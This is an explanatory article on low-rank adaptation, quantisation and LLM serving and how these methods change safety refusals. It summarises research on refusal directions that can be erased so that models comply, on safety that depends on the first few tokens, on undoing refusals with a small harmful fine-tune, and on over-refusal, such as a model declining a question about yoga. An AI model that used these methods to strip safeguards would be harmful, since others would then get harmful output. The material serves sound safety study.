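# Efficient fine-tuning and serving of large language models and their effect on safety

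## How does a chat model learn to refuse, and what makes it costly to run?

Efficient fine-tuning and serving methods reduce the memory and computation needed to adapt a large language model to a new task and to run it for many users. Two of the most common are low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the model itself unchanged, and quantisation, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. People usually apply these methods to chat models that have already gone through safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The methods can change which requests the model declines, and since 2023 a growing number of experiments have measured by how much.

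### Tokens, weights and activations

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software around the model picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 runs of the model.

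The weights are the numbers that determine this computation. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed while the model answers users. A "7B" model has about 7 billion weights. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a text, and they differ for every text.

Nearly all chat models today are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers, typically about 30 in a model of 7 or 8 billion weights. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and every layer adds two things to it. The attention part adds information from earlier tokens. The MLP part (for multilayer perceptron, a plain feed-forward network) then adds the result of a computation on that one token's vector. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as

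x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ), and then xᵢ (next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ),

where xᵢ is the vector of the i-th token. After the last layer the model turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token and rescales the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

### Where refusals come from

In pretraining, the first and by far the longest phase, the model predicts the next token across a huge collection of text. For each token, the training procedure computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The result is a base model, which continues text and will often continue a harmful request with an answer.

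Developers turn a base model into a chat model with further training. In instruction tuning (or supervised fine-tuning), the model trains on pairs of requests and good replies, typically with the same loss as in pretraining but computed only on the tokens of the reply. Some of the requests are harmful, and the replies to those are refusals. Preference training uses comparisons in which annotators mark the better of two replies to the same request. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model, a second network that predicts these judgements, and then trains the chat model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the comparisons. If annotators prefer the refusal whenever a request is harmful, both methods make refusals to such requests more likely.

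Safety training can use a fairly small dataset. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) describes RealSafe-R1-7B, a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B that was safety-trained on about 15,000 examples. Roughly 10,000 were plain harmful requests and 5,000 were jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get past a refusal.

A model generates a refusal as ordinary text, using the same weights it uses to generate recipes and code. A provider may run a separate filter alongside the model, but the model itself has no component that checks requests before it starts generating text. Changing the weights, or the arithmetic that the hardware does with them, can therefore change refusals too.

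### How researchers count refusals

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one, as when someone asks how to kill a process on their computer. Researchers report it as the share of harmless test requests that the model declines. Both rates are needed to judge a model, since one that declines everything has a refusal rate of 100%.

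Studies of refusal also need a judge, a model or set of rules that decides which replies count as refusals. The crudest judge looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues used one, but phrase-matching doesn't measure whether a reply is coherent or contains anything harmful, so they added a safety score from Llama Guard 2, a classifier that Meta trained to detect harmful content. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, ran every reply through four such classifiers and recorded a refusal when at least three agreed. Judges make errors, and the choice of judge can change a study's result.

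Many studies instead report harmfulness, the share of harmful requests that get a reply the judge labels harmful. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, used GPT-4 as the judge on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. They call this share the harmfulness rate, or the attack success rate when someone is trying to get around the refusal. The harmfulness rate and the refusal rate may not add up to 100%, because a reply can ramble without refusing or helping.

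Perplexity measures general quality, or more exactly how poorly a model predicts a reference text. One averages the loss −log p over the N tokens of the text and takes the exponential:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ).

Engineers who compress a model often track its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Perplexity averages over thousands of tokens of ordinary text, but a refusal can depend on one or two tokens, so compression may change refusals considerably while barely changing perplexity.

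### The first few tokens of a reply

Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the HEx-PHI requests, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. They then tested the base versions of these models. When the models wrote the whole reply themselves, the Llama base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma one to 85.4%. When the models had to continue a reply that began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Pretraining has evidently already taught a model how to continue text that begins with an apology, so safety training can reach a very low harmfulness rate by doing little more than making such openings likely.

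Chat models seem to refuse mainly through the first few tokens of their answers. Qi and colleagues gave each chat model and its base version the same harmful answers and used KL divergence to measure how much the two models' probabilities differed at each token. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a chat model gets past its usual opening, then, little stops it from continuing a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first 40.

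Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness of safety training to the data. People do not naturally write examples that start to answer a harmful request and then break off to refuse, so instruction tuning leaves that case out. RLHF scores replies that the model itself produces, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the bad openings that would be penalized. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that the loss also contributes, because early tokens receive a stronger training signal than later ones, which depend on a long context that dilutes it. Qi and colleagues tested the missing-data explanation directly by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins and then turns into a refusal, mixed with harmless requests. When the model was given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the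 rate of harmful continuations dropped from 42.1% to 2.8%.

The same concentration helps explain why later tuning can undo refusals so fast. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most, and six weight updates raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and their shallowness is not inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a version that presents the training pairs in stages, and found that the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100 of the reply. With *SAVeR²* (2026), a method that builds safety into a model's reasoning, the model's divergence from the base model stayed high well into the response on harmful requests and low on general ones.

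Reasoning models write out a train of thought before they answer. Ri and colleagues found that four open-weight reasoning models (models whose weights anyone can download) rarely reconsidered whether to refuse during this thinking. A simple classifier, given only the activations at the first token of the thinking, could predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. It scored between 0.84 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After about the first fifth of the thinking, the outcome rarely changed. Deciding early is not always a mistake, since many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless, but the start of a reply still has a large influence on whether newer models refuse.

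### A direction for refusal

Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal in the activations. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations of each group at a given layer and token position, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is itself a vector, and it points from the harmless group towards the harmful one. Out of the candidates from all layers and positions they chose the vector that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions. This is the refusal direction. To erase it, they replaced every activation x with

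x − (r · x) r,

where r is the refusal direction scaled to length one. The operation removes the part of x that lies along r and leaves everything else in place. To strengthen refusal they added the unscaled vector to the activations at one layer.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports experiments on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Erasing one direction from the models' internal activations made them begin to comply with harmful requests, though they had refused nearly all of the 100 tested before. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga can be dangerous. Erasing the direction barely changed general ability, so the usual tests can miss the loss of refusals. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 79.9 before.

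Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and leave open what the direction represents, which could be "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal. Later, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reported cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

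Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, from refusing hate speech to not answering questions that are too vague. In Gemma-2-9B, the similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Pushing the activations along any of them still had almost the same effect, increasing both refusals of harmful requests and over-refusals. Erasing the safety direction removed safety refusals but left a refusal rate of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the categories unrelated to safety. "A single direction" is therefore probably too strong a description of what these models represent, though it has held up well as an account of how easily one can turn safety refusals up or down.

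The refusal direction and the first tokens are also connected. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked refusal directions in DeepSeek-R1-Distill reasoning models and ordinary chat models with the same ancestry. While the models read a harmful request, the refusal signal was fairly similar in each pair. At the first generated token, it dropped sharply in the reasoning models, which mostly began with words like "Okay". Forcing a safety-related token such as "Safety" into that position cut the attack success rate from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-weight model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-weight one.

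### Which weights carry the refusals

Activations are computed anew for each request, but tuning and quantisation change the weights. To find which weights matter for refusal, Zong and colleagues took two pairs of models. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one was safety-trained, and the researchers copied selected weight matrices from it into the other. One pair was RealSafe-R1-7B and the DeepSeek model it came from. The other was saferlhf_ultra_sft, a safety-tuned Llama, and Llama-3.1-8B. From each of three sets of harmful prompts, they kept 30 that the safety-trained model refused and its partner complied with, and they checked the answers by hand.

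| Refusals out of 30 after the transplant | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe pair, attention weights | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| RealSafe pair, MLP weights | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| Llama pair, attention weights | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama pair, MLP weights | 21 | 4 | 17 |

In a repeat on the RealSafe pair, the model with transplanted MLP weights refused 61 of 100 harmful prompts, and the model with transplanted attention weights refused 8. The MLP weights also transferred some over-refusal. Of 100 harmless prompts that the safety-trained model wrongly refused, the model with the MLP weights refused 33 and the model with the attention weights refused 2.

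Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added them one at a time, each time choosing the block that added the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, but their lead was small. In the larger test, this block alone produced only 13 refusals out of 100, compared with 11 for the next best block. The blocks also interact, since six of the seven together produced 64 refusals and adding the last one reduced the count to 61.

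The MLP weights have a large advantage in both pairs, but part of it may come from moving more weights, since the MLP matrices in Llama-3.1-8B hold about four times as many as the attention matrices. The evidence also covers only two pairs of models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. Because the prompts were chosen for disagreement between the two models, the results show how well refusal transfers, not how often a model refuses in ordinary use. Still, the finding is a reason to ask which matrices a tuning or compression method changes.

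### Where the cost lies

A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight. Qwen3-14B takes about 28 GB, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training with reinforcement learning. The hardware has to hold all the weights in fast memory and, in a standard model, read them for each new token. It also has to hold the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens of every conversation and grows with the length of the text and the number of users.

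Full fine-tuning, in which every weight may change, needs far more memory. For each weight, the training software stores a gradient, a number that gives the direction and size of the change that would lower the loss. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It also updates a 32-bit copy of the weight, since many updates are too small to register at 16 bits. *ZeRO* (2019) gave the memory figures for this setup, and *SlideDP* (2026) and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still use them.

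| Stored during full fine-tuning | Bytes per weight | For 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's two averages, 32-bit | 8 | 56 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

Some set-ups also keep the gradients at 32 bits, as *ChunkFT* (2026) assumes, which brings the total to 18 bytes per weight, or 126 GB for a 7-billion-weight model. Activations need additional memory, which grows with longer texts and larger batches. An H100, a common data-centre processor, has 80 GB of memory, which is ample for running a model of this size but not enough to fully fine-tune it in the standard way. *What Broke & Why* notes that even a model with 1.7 billion weights can need around 50 GB in a reinforcement-learning run when the software that generates practice replies runs on the same card.

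These costs create demand for cheaper methods, such as adapting a finished chat model with LoRA, rounding its weights to 4 bits or serving it to many users at once. People apply these methods after safety training has ended, and none of them includes a check that the model still refuses what it was trained to refuse.

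## How do low-rank tuning and quantisation cut the cost?

Full fine-tuning takes 16 bytes of memory per weight, of which only 2 hold the model itself. LoRA avoids most of the other 14 because it trains very few weights. Quantisation shrinks the 2 bytes that hold the model, which serving also requires.

### A small correction to a large matrix

Most of a transformer's weights sit in matrices. A matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx, using one weight for each pair of an input number and an output number. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving W fixed and learning a correction to it:

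W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r, and A is r × k, so BA has the same shape as W. The user chooses the rank r, usually between 8 and 64, and the constant α, which sets the strength of the correction. The adapted model uses the matrix W′. The trained A and B matrices from all the adapted layers make up the adapter.

A typical matrix in a 7-billion-weight model is 4096 by 4096 and has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B each have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 weights. The adapter for this matrix therefore has 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the original 16.8 million.

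The rank limits how complex the correction can be. At rank 1, A is a single row and B is a single column. Multiplying x by A gives one number, which measures how well x matches one pattern. The layer multiplies B by this number and adds the result to its output. Rank 16 allows 16 such pairs. Hu and colleagues expected a low rank to be enough because earlier research had suggested that fine-tuning needs only a few independent changes. On GPT-3, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough for their tasks, compared with a full rank of 12,288.

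Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. Dividing by r keeps the first updates about the same size at every rank, so a user can usually change the rank without searching for a new learning rate (the size of each training step).

Full fine-tuning of the 4096-by-4096 matrix takes about 268 MB of memory, at 16 bytes per weight. LoRA takes 34 MB to store the fixed 16-bit matrix and 2 MB to train the adapter. Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA cut the GPU memory needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

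The saving in computation is smaller. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an experimental article from an AI company, counts the multiplications for a square matrix with N rows. Full fine-tuning needs N² to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to earlier layers and N² to compute the gradient of the weights, or 3N² per token. LoRA still needs the first two but replaces the third with work on the small matrices, for a total of 2N² + 6Nr. With N = 4096 and r = 16, that is 67% of the multiplications in full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the experiments with its own training software, gives the same figure.

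### Merging one adapter, serving thousands

Older adapter designs added layers to the model, which slowed it down. In a test on GPT-2 medium with one short request at a time, Hu and colleagues measured delays of 21% and 30% for two such designs. A LoRA adapter need not cause a delay, because one can compute W′ once, store it in place of W and discard A and B. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original.

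Keeping the adapter separate, rather than merging it into the model, saves storage. Hu and colleagues adapted two attention matrices per layer of GPT-3 at rank 4, which produced a 35 MB adapter for a 350 GB model. Storing 100 adapted versions would take 354 GB with one shared base model and 100 adapters, compared with 35 TB for 100 full models.

A server can also run many adapters at once. An adapted layer adds the adapter's own term to Wx, and W is the same for every user. *S-LoRA*, a system built by Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), keeps all adapters in the computer's main memory and copies an adapter to the graphics processor (GPU) when a request needs it. The GPU computes Wx for a whole batch of requests together, then computes each request's small adapter term separately and adds it.

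On one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, the system served Llama-7B with 2,000 rank-8 adapters at 7.61 requests per second, compared with 8.05 with five. Running separate merged copies gave 2.04 requests per second with five adapters and ran out of memory at 100. Merging was faster when all requests used one adapter, but its performance fell with more than two because the server had to keep switching between adapters.

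Other systems mostly refine this arrangement. *Punica* (2023), developed at the same time, groups requests for the same adapter so the GPU can process them together. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes how adapters share GPU memory with the base weights and the key-value cache, so a server with many adapters has less room for long conversations. Serving adapters of different ranks together also causes problems. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025), by researchers at Microsoft and two universities, reports production servers with hundreds of adapters on one base model. It found that moving adapters between GPUs according to their rank and traffic could double throughput.

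Each of those adapters produces a different model, which may refuse different requests. A provider that tests only the base model has not tested the other models its server can run.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on the models they tried, but many of their tasks were easy by later standards. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) chose harder ones in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, using either billions of tokens of raw text or a smaller set of questions and answers, and searched for a good learning rate for each method. Their best scores with a high-rank adapter, on HumanEval (164 programming problems) for code and GSM8K (grade-school word problems) for maths, were as follows.

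| Training data | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, up to 20 billion tokens of raw text | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Maths, up to 20 billion tokens of raw text | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Code, 73 million tokens of questions and answers | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Maths, 103 million tokens of questions and answers | 63.4% | 64.2% |

Rank 256 is high, and models with more common ranks scored lower. After four passes over the code questions, the rank-16 model scored 35.8% and the rank-64 model scored 41.7%.

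Thinking Machines Lab attributes the pattern to adapter capacity. Networks can store roughly 2 bits per weight, and text carries about 1 bit per token that a model cannot already predict. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter for all layers has 0.7 billion weights, so it can store about 1.4 billion bits. That is more than enough for 100 million tokens of questions and answers but far too little for 20 billion tokens of raw text. This estimate is only a rough guide, because by the same arithmetic a rank-64 adapter has room for the code questions, yet Biderman and colleagues found that it performed well below full fine-tuning.

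The company's experiments used Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and ranks from 1 to 512. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA reached the same loss as full fine-tuning in the same number of steps. Low-rank adapters did worse than full fine-tuning when the dataset exceeded their capacity. In some settings, LoRA also did worse when training used large batches, and a higher rank did not help.

LoRA also had to cover the MLP matrices. An adapter with 0.25 billion weights on the attention matrices alone did worse than one with 0.24 billion on the MLP matrices. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, and many users copied them, but the standard advice is now to adapt all the matrices. Ordinary LoRA training therefore now changes the MLP weights, which accounted for most of the refusals in the transplants by Zong and colleagues.

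Reinforcement learning needs very little adapter capacity. Each attempt at a problem earns one reward, which carries about 1 bit of information in the simplest case. Ten thousand maths problems with 32 attempts each provide about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million weights. Thinking Machines Lab found that rank 1 matched full fine-tuning on such problems. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), an overview of the field, cites work in which RLHF with LoRA matched or slightly beat RLHF with full fine-tuning on LLaMA-7B. Developers can therefore use LoRA for safety training. A tiny adapter also has more than enough capacity to learn from the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues used to undo safety training.

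More recent comparisons show that LoRA can come close to full fine-tuning, although much depends on the choice of learning rate. In experiments at Thinking Machines Lab, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses one rate for both is unfair to one of them. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a text classifier to recognise unsafe prompts, with 15 runs per method. Full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. But the learning rates, fixed in advance, were four times too high for both methods, which lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, so the gap may be due more to the rates than to the methods. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that most of the advantage of the many proposed improvements to LoRA disappeared once every method had a well-chosen rate. In *SRPO* (2026),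 a method for training models to reason, a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of the full fine-tuning score on AIME'24, a hard maths contest, with about a third of the memory.

### What LoRA does to the weights

Two models can score the same on a task and still have quite different weights. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning produced weight changes with a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings allow. LoRA's changes may also be smaller overall. In the reinforcement-learning runs described in *What Broke & Why*, LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning and did not change the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, or the output layer, which turns vectors into scores.

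Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked at the structure of the changes. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called its singular value. The researchers compared the ten strongest pieces of each tuned matrix with all the pieces of the original. They called a direction y in the tuned matrix an intruder dimension if

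maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε,

where the xᵢ are the directions in the original matrix, a cosine of 1 means the same direction, and ε is a threshold that they varied. An intruder dimension is thus a direction unlike any in the original model.

LoRA produced intruder dimensions in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256, while full fine-tuning almost never did. At rank 2048, the maths model had none. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to directions the model already had.

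These new directions, called intruder dimensions, seem to cause forgetting, the loss of abilities learned in pretraining. When Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix of a maths-tuned LLaMA2-7B to 30% of its strength, test accuracy fell by 0.1% and forgetting fell by a third. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. This experiment is better evidence than the correlation they also found, because they changed the suspected cause and measured the effect.

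LoRA still usually forgets less than full fine-tuning. In the code experiments by Biderman and colleagues, models averaged 50.9% on three tests of common sense and science after rank-64 LoRA, and 41.4% after full fine-tuning. In the mathematics experiments, the difference nearly vanished at rank 256. Shuttleworth and colleagues found less forgetting with LoRA even when both methods learned the task equally well, but a high learning rate or a poor choice of α could reverse the result. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found a substantial loss of older abilities with plain LoRA, and recovered about 4 percentage points by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for those abilities.

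However, when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained models on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA adapter before starting the next task, the LoRA models lost earlier skills faster than fully fine-tuned ones at every rank, as intruder dimensions accumulated. That experiment used RoBERTa, a small model for classifying text, so the result may not carry over to chat models. None of these studies measured refusals.

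### Rounding weights to 4 bits

A 16-bit code has 65,536 possible values and a 4-bit code has 16. The simplest way to convert weights from 16 bits to 4 is round-to-nearest. The software finds the largest absolute value in a group of weights and sets a scale so that this value falls on the highest level. It then divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and stores the whole numbers with the scale. Multiplying them by the scale later gives approximations of the original weights.

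The four weights 0.12, −0.33, 0.70 and 0.21 can be quantised to levels from −7 to 7. The largest weight is 0.70, so the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.1 | Stored number | Restored weight | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.21 | 2.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

If 0.70 were replaced by 7.0, an outlier much larger than the other weights in its group, the scale would become 1.0. The other weights divided by 1.0 would still be 0.12, −0.33 and 0.21, so all three would round to zero.

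Quantising weights in small groups limits the effect of an outlier to the weights that share its scale, but every scale takes up memory. With 4-bit weights in groups of 128 and a 16-bit scale for each group, the average is 4.125 bits per weight, so a model with 7 billion weights takes 3.6 GB instead of the 14 GB it needs at 16 bits. Activations also have outliers. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method, LLM.int8(), that keeps the few activation dimensions with outliers at higher precision and rounds the rest to 8 bits.

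Many systems round only the weights. They store them as 4-bit numbers and, as *LoftQ* (2023) describes, use a lookup table to convert them back to high precision whenever a multiplication needs them. The multiplications take as much computation as before, but generation speeds up because most of the time goes to fetching weights from memory, and there is now about a quarter as much data to fetch. Frantar and colleagues measured speed-ups of about 3.25 times on an A100 and 4.5 times on a cheaper card, using a 175-billion-weight model compressed further, to 3 bits.

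### Using sample text to round better

Round-to-nearest needs only the weights. It works well at 8 bits, but *LQ-LoRA* (2023) notes that researchers have found it difficult at 4 bits and below. More accurate methods run a small amount of sample text, called calibration data, through the model to find which rounding errors matter.

GPTQ tries to preserve what each layer computes. If X holds the inputs that the layer receives on the calibration text, the method looks for rounded weights Ŵ that make

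‖WX − ŴX‖²

as small as possible, which is the squared difference between the layer's outputs before and after rounding. It rounds one column of weights at a time. After each column, it adjusts the columns it has not yet rounded so that they make up for the error.

A small example shows why this helps. Suppose a layer has two weights, 0.14 and 0.24, and both inputs are always 1, so the correct output is 0.38. With a scale of 0.1, round-to-nearest gives weights of 0.1 and 0.2 and an output of 0.3. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.1, adds the missing 0.04 to the second, and then rounds the resulting 0.28 to 0.3. The output is 0.4, which is much closer to 0.38, although the second weight is further from its original value than with round-to-nearest.

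With real inputs, the size of each adjustment depends on how strongly the inputs vary together. GPTQ reads this from the matrix H = 2XXᵀ. If it rounds weight w to the value q(w), it changes the remaining weights by

δ = −[(w − q(w)) / (H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ] · (H⁻¹)ⱼ,

where j is the position of w, (H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ is one number on the diagonal of the inverse of H, and (H⁻¹)ⱼ is the column it sits in. An older method used the same formula but picked the best weight to round next in every row, which took too long for large models. Frantar and colleagues found that one fixed order for all rows worked almost as well. With that change and a few others, they quantised a model with 175 billion weights in about four hours on one GPU.

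Activation-aware weight quantisation (AWQ) is based on the observation that a few weights matter far more than others. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) rounded the weights of OPT-6.7B to 3 bits with round-to-nearest, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping 1% of the weight columns at 16 bits lowered the perplexity to 11.39 when they chose the columns that received the largest activations, but only to 22.37 when they chose those with the largest weights.

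Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit columns is awkward for hardware, so AWQ protects the important columns by scaling them. It multiplies a column by a factor s before rounding and divides the matching input by s. Without rounding, this would leave the output unchanged. In the group of four above, suppose −0.33 is the important weight and s is 2. The weight becomes −0.66, which rounds to −0.7 and counts as −0.35 after the division, so the error falls from 0.03 to 0.02. The largest weight in the group is still 0.70, so the scale and the other three weights' rounding errors stay the same. Too large a factor would raise the scale and make those errors worse, so AWQ tries a range of factors for each layer and keeps those that change the output least. On OPT-6.7B at 3 bits, it reached a perplexity of 11.39, as good as the mixed version.

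Both methods depend on the calibration text, but to different degrees. GPTQ fits individual weights to it, which Lin and colleagues argue can cause overfitting. AWQ uses it only to measure the average size of the activations and to compare scaling factors. If the calibration text contains no harmful requests, neither method directly measures whether the quantised model still refuses them.

Many people who run models on their own computers use GGUF files, the format of the program llama.cpp, with rounding schemes called k-quants. The common 4-bit scheme, Q4_K, divides the weights into large blocks of 256 and each of those into eight small blocks of 32. Every small block has its own scale and lowest value, so its 16 levels can cover a range that is not centred on zero. To save space, the scheme rounds these scales and lowest values to 6 bits each and stores two 16-bit numbers per large block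 to restore them, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight. Popular builds such as Q4_K_M also keep some of the more sensitive matrices at about 6 bits per weight.

K-quants need no data, but a user can supply an "importance matrix", which records how large the inputs to each column of weights were on some sample text. The conversion program then gives priority to reducing errors in the columns with large inputs. Two builds with the same label can therefore contain different weights, depending on whether their makers used an importance matrix and what text it was computed from.

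### Low-bit floating-point formats

The levels in the first example are evenly spaced. Floating-point formats instead use some bits for an exponent, which places levels close together near zero and further apart for large numbers. FP8 stores a number in 8 bits. Its usual version for weights has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits. A 4-bit float can represent only eight sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. MXFP4 groups these numbers into blocks of 32 that share a scale, which must be a power of two. The scale takes 8 bits, so each weight takes 4.25 bits on average. Nvidia's variant, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 and a finer scale.

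Here is what happens to the four example weights, using FP8 without any scale and MXFP4 with the standard rule for choosing one.

| Format | 0.12, −0.33, 0.70, 0.21 | 0.12, −0.33, 7.0, 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit whole numbers | 0.1, −0.3, 0.7, 0.2 | 0, 0, 7, 0 |
| MXFP4 | 0.125, −0.375, 0.75, 0.188 | 0, −0.5, 6, 0 |
| FP8 | 0.117, −0.344, 0.688, 0.203 | 0.117, −0.344, 7, 0.203 |

FP8 handles the outlier well but uses twice the memory of a 4-bit format. MXFP4 reduces the outlier from 7 to 6 and still loses two of the three small weights. Its finer levels near zero help a little, but an outlier is still a problem for any 4-bit format with a shared scale.

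Rounding weights to these formats requires no data, though the formats also work with calibration methods. Many FP8 systems round the activations too, either computing the scale for each activation as it arrives or fixing the scales beforehand from sample text. Recent processors can multiply FP8 numbers directly, and Nvidia's Blackwell generation can also multiply 4-bit floats, so these formats speed up arithmetic as well as memory traffic.

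Servers already combine these formats with LoRA. *EpiLoRA* (2026) describes a system for running adapters on low-precision models and compares it with vLLM, a widely used serving program. In that comparison, vLLM ran fastest with an NVFP4 base model on Blackwell hardware and an FP8 base model on other hardware, with the adapters added on top. An adapter trained on 16-bit weights may therefore run on rounded ones.

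### Training an adapter on a 4-bit model

LoRA still keeps the base model in memory during training, at 2 bytes per weight. *QLoRA* (2023) reduces this memory by storing the base model at 4 bits per weight and training a 16-bit adapter on it. For each multiplication, the software converts the stored weights back to 16 bits. Gradients flow back through these weights to the adapter, and only the adapter changes.

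QLoRA uses its own format, NF4. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve centred near zero, and NF4 places its 16 levels so that each would receive about the same number of weights from such a curve. QLoRA also quantises the scales. A 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds 0.5 bits per weight, and *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026) reports that rounding the scales to 8 bits saves about 0.37 bits per weight. When the GPU is about to run out of memory, QLoRA moves optimiser data to the computer's main memory.

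Training a rank-16 adapter on a 4-bit model with 7 billion weights takes less than 5 GB of memory plus the activations, compared with 112 GB for full fine-tuning. QLoRA therefore makes it possible to fine-tune a model this size on a single consumer graphics card. It is still used, for example in *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026).

Training fits the adapter to one particular 4-bit base, so the adapter may partly correct for that base's rounding errors. Users often merge it into the original 16-bit weights afterwards, and some then quantise the result again with GPTQ or as a GGUF file, so the model they serve differs slightly from the one they trained.

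### Rounding after training or training for it

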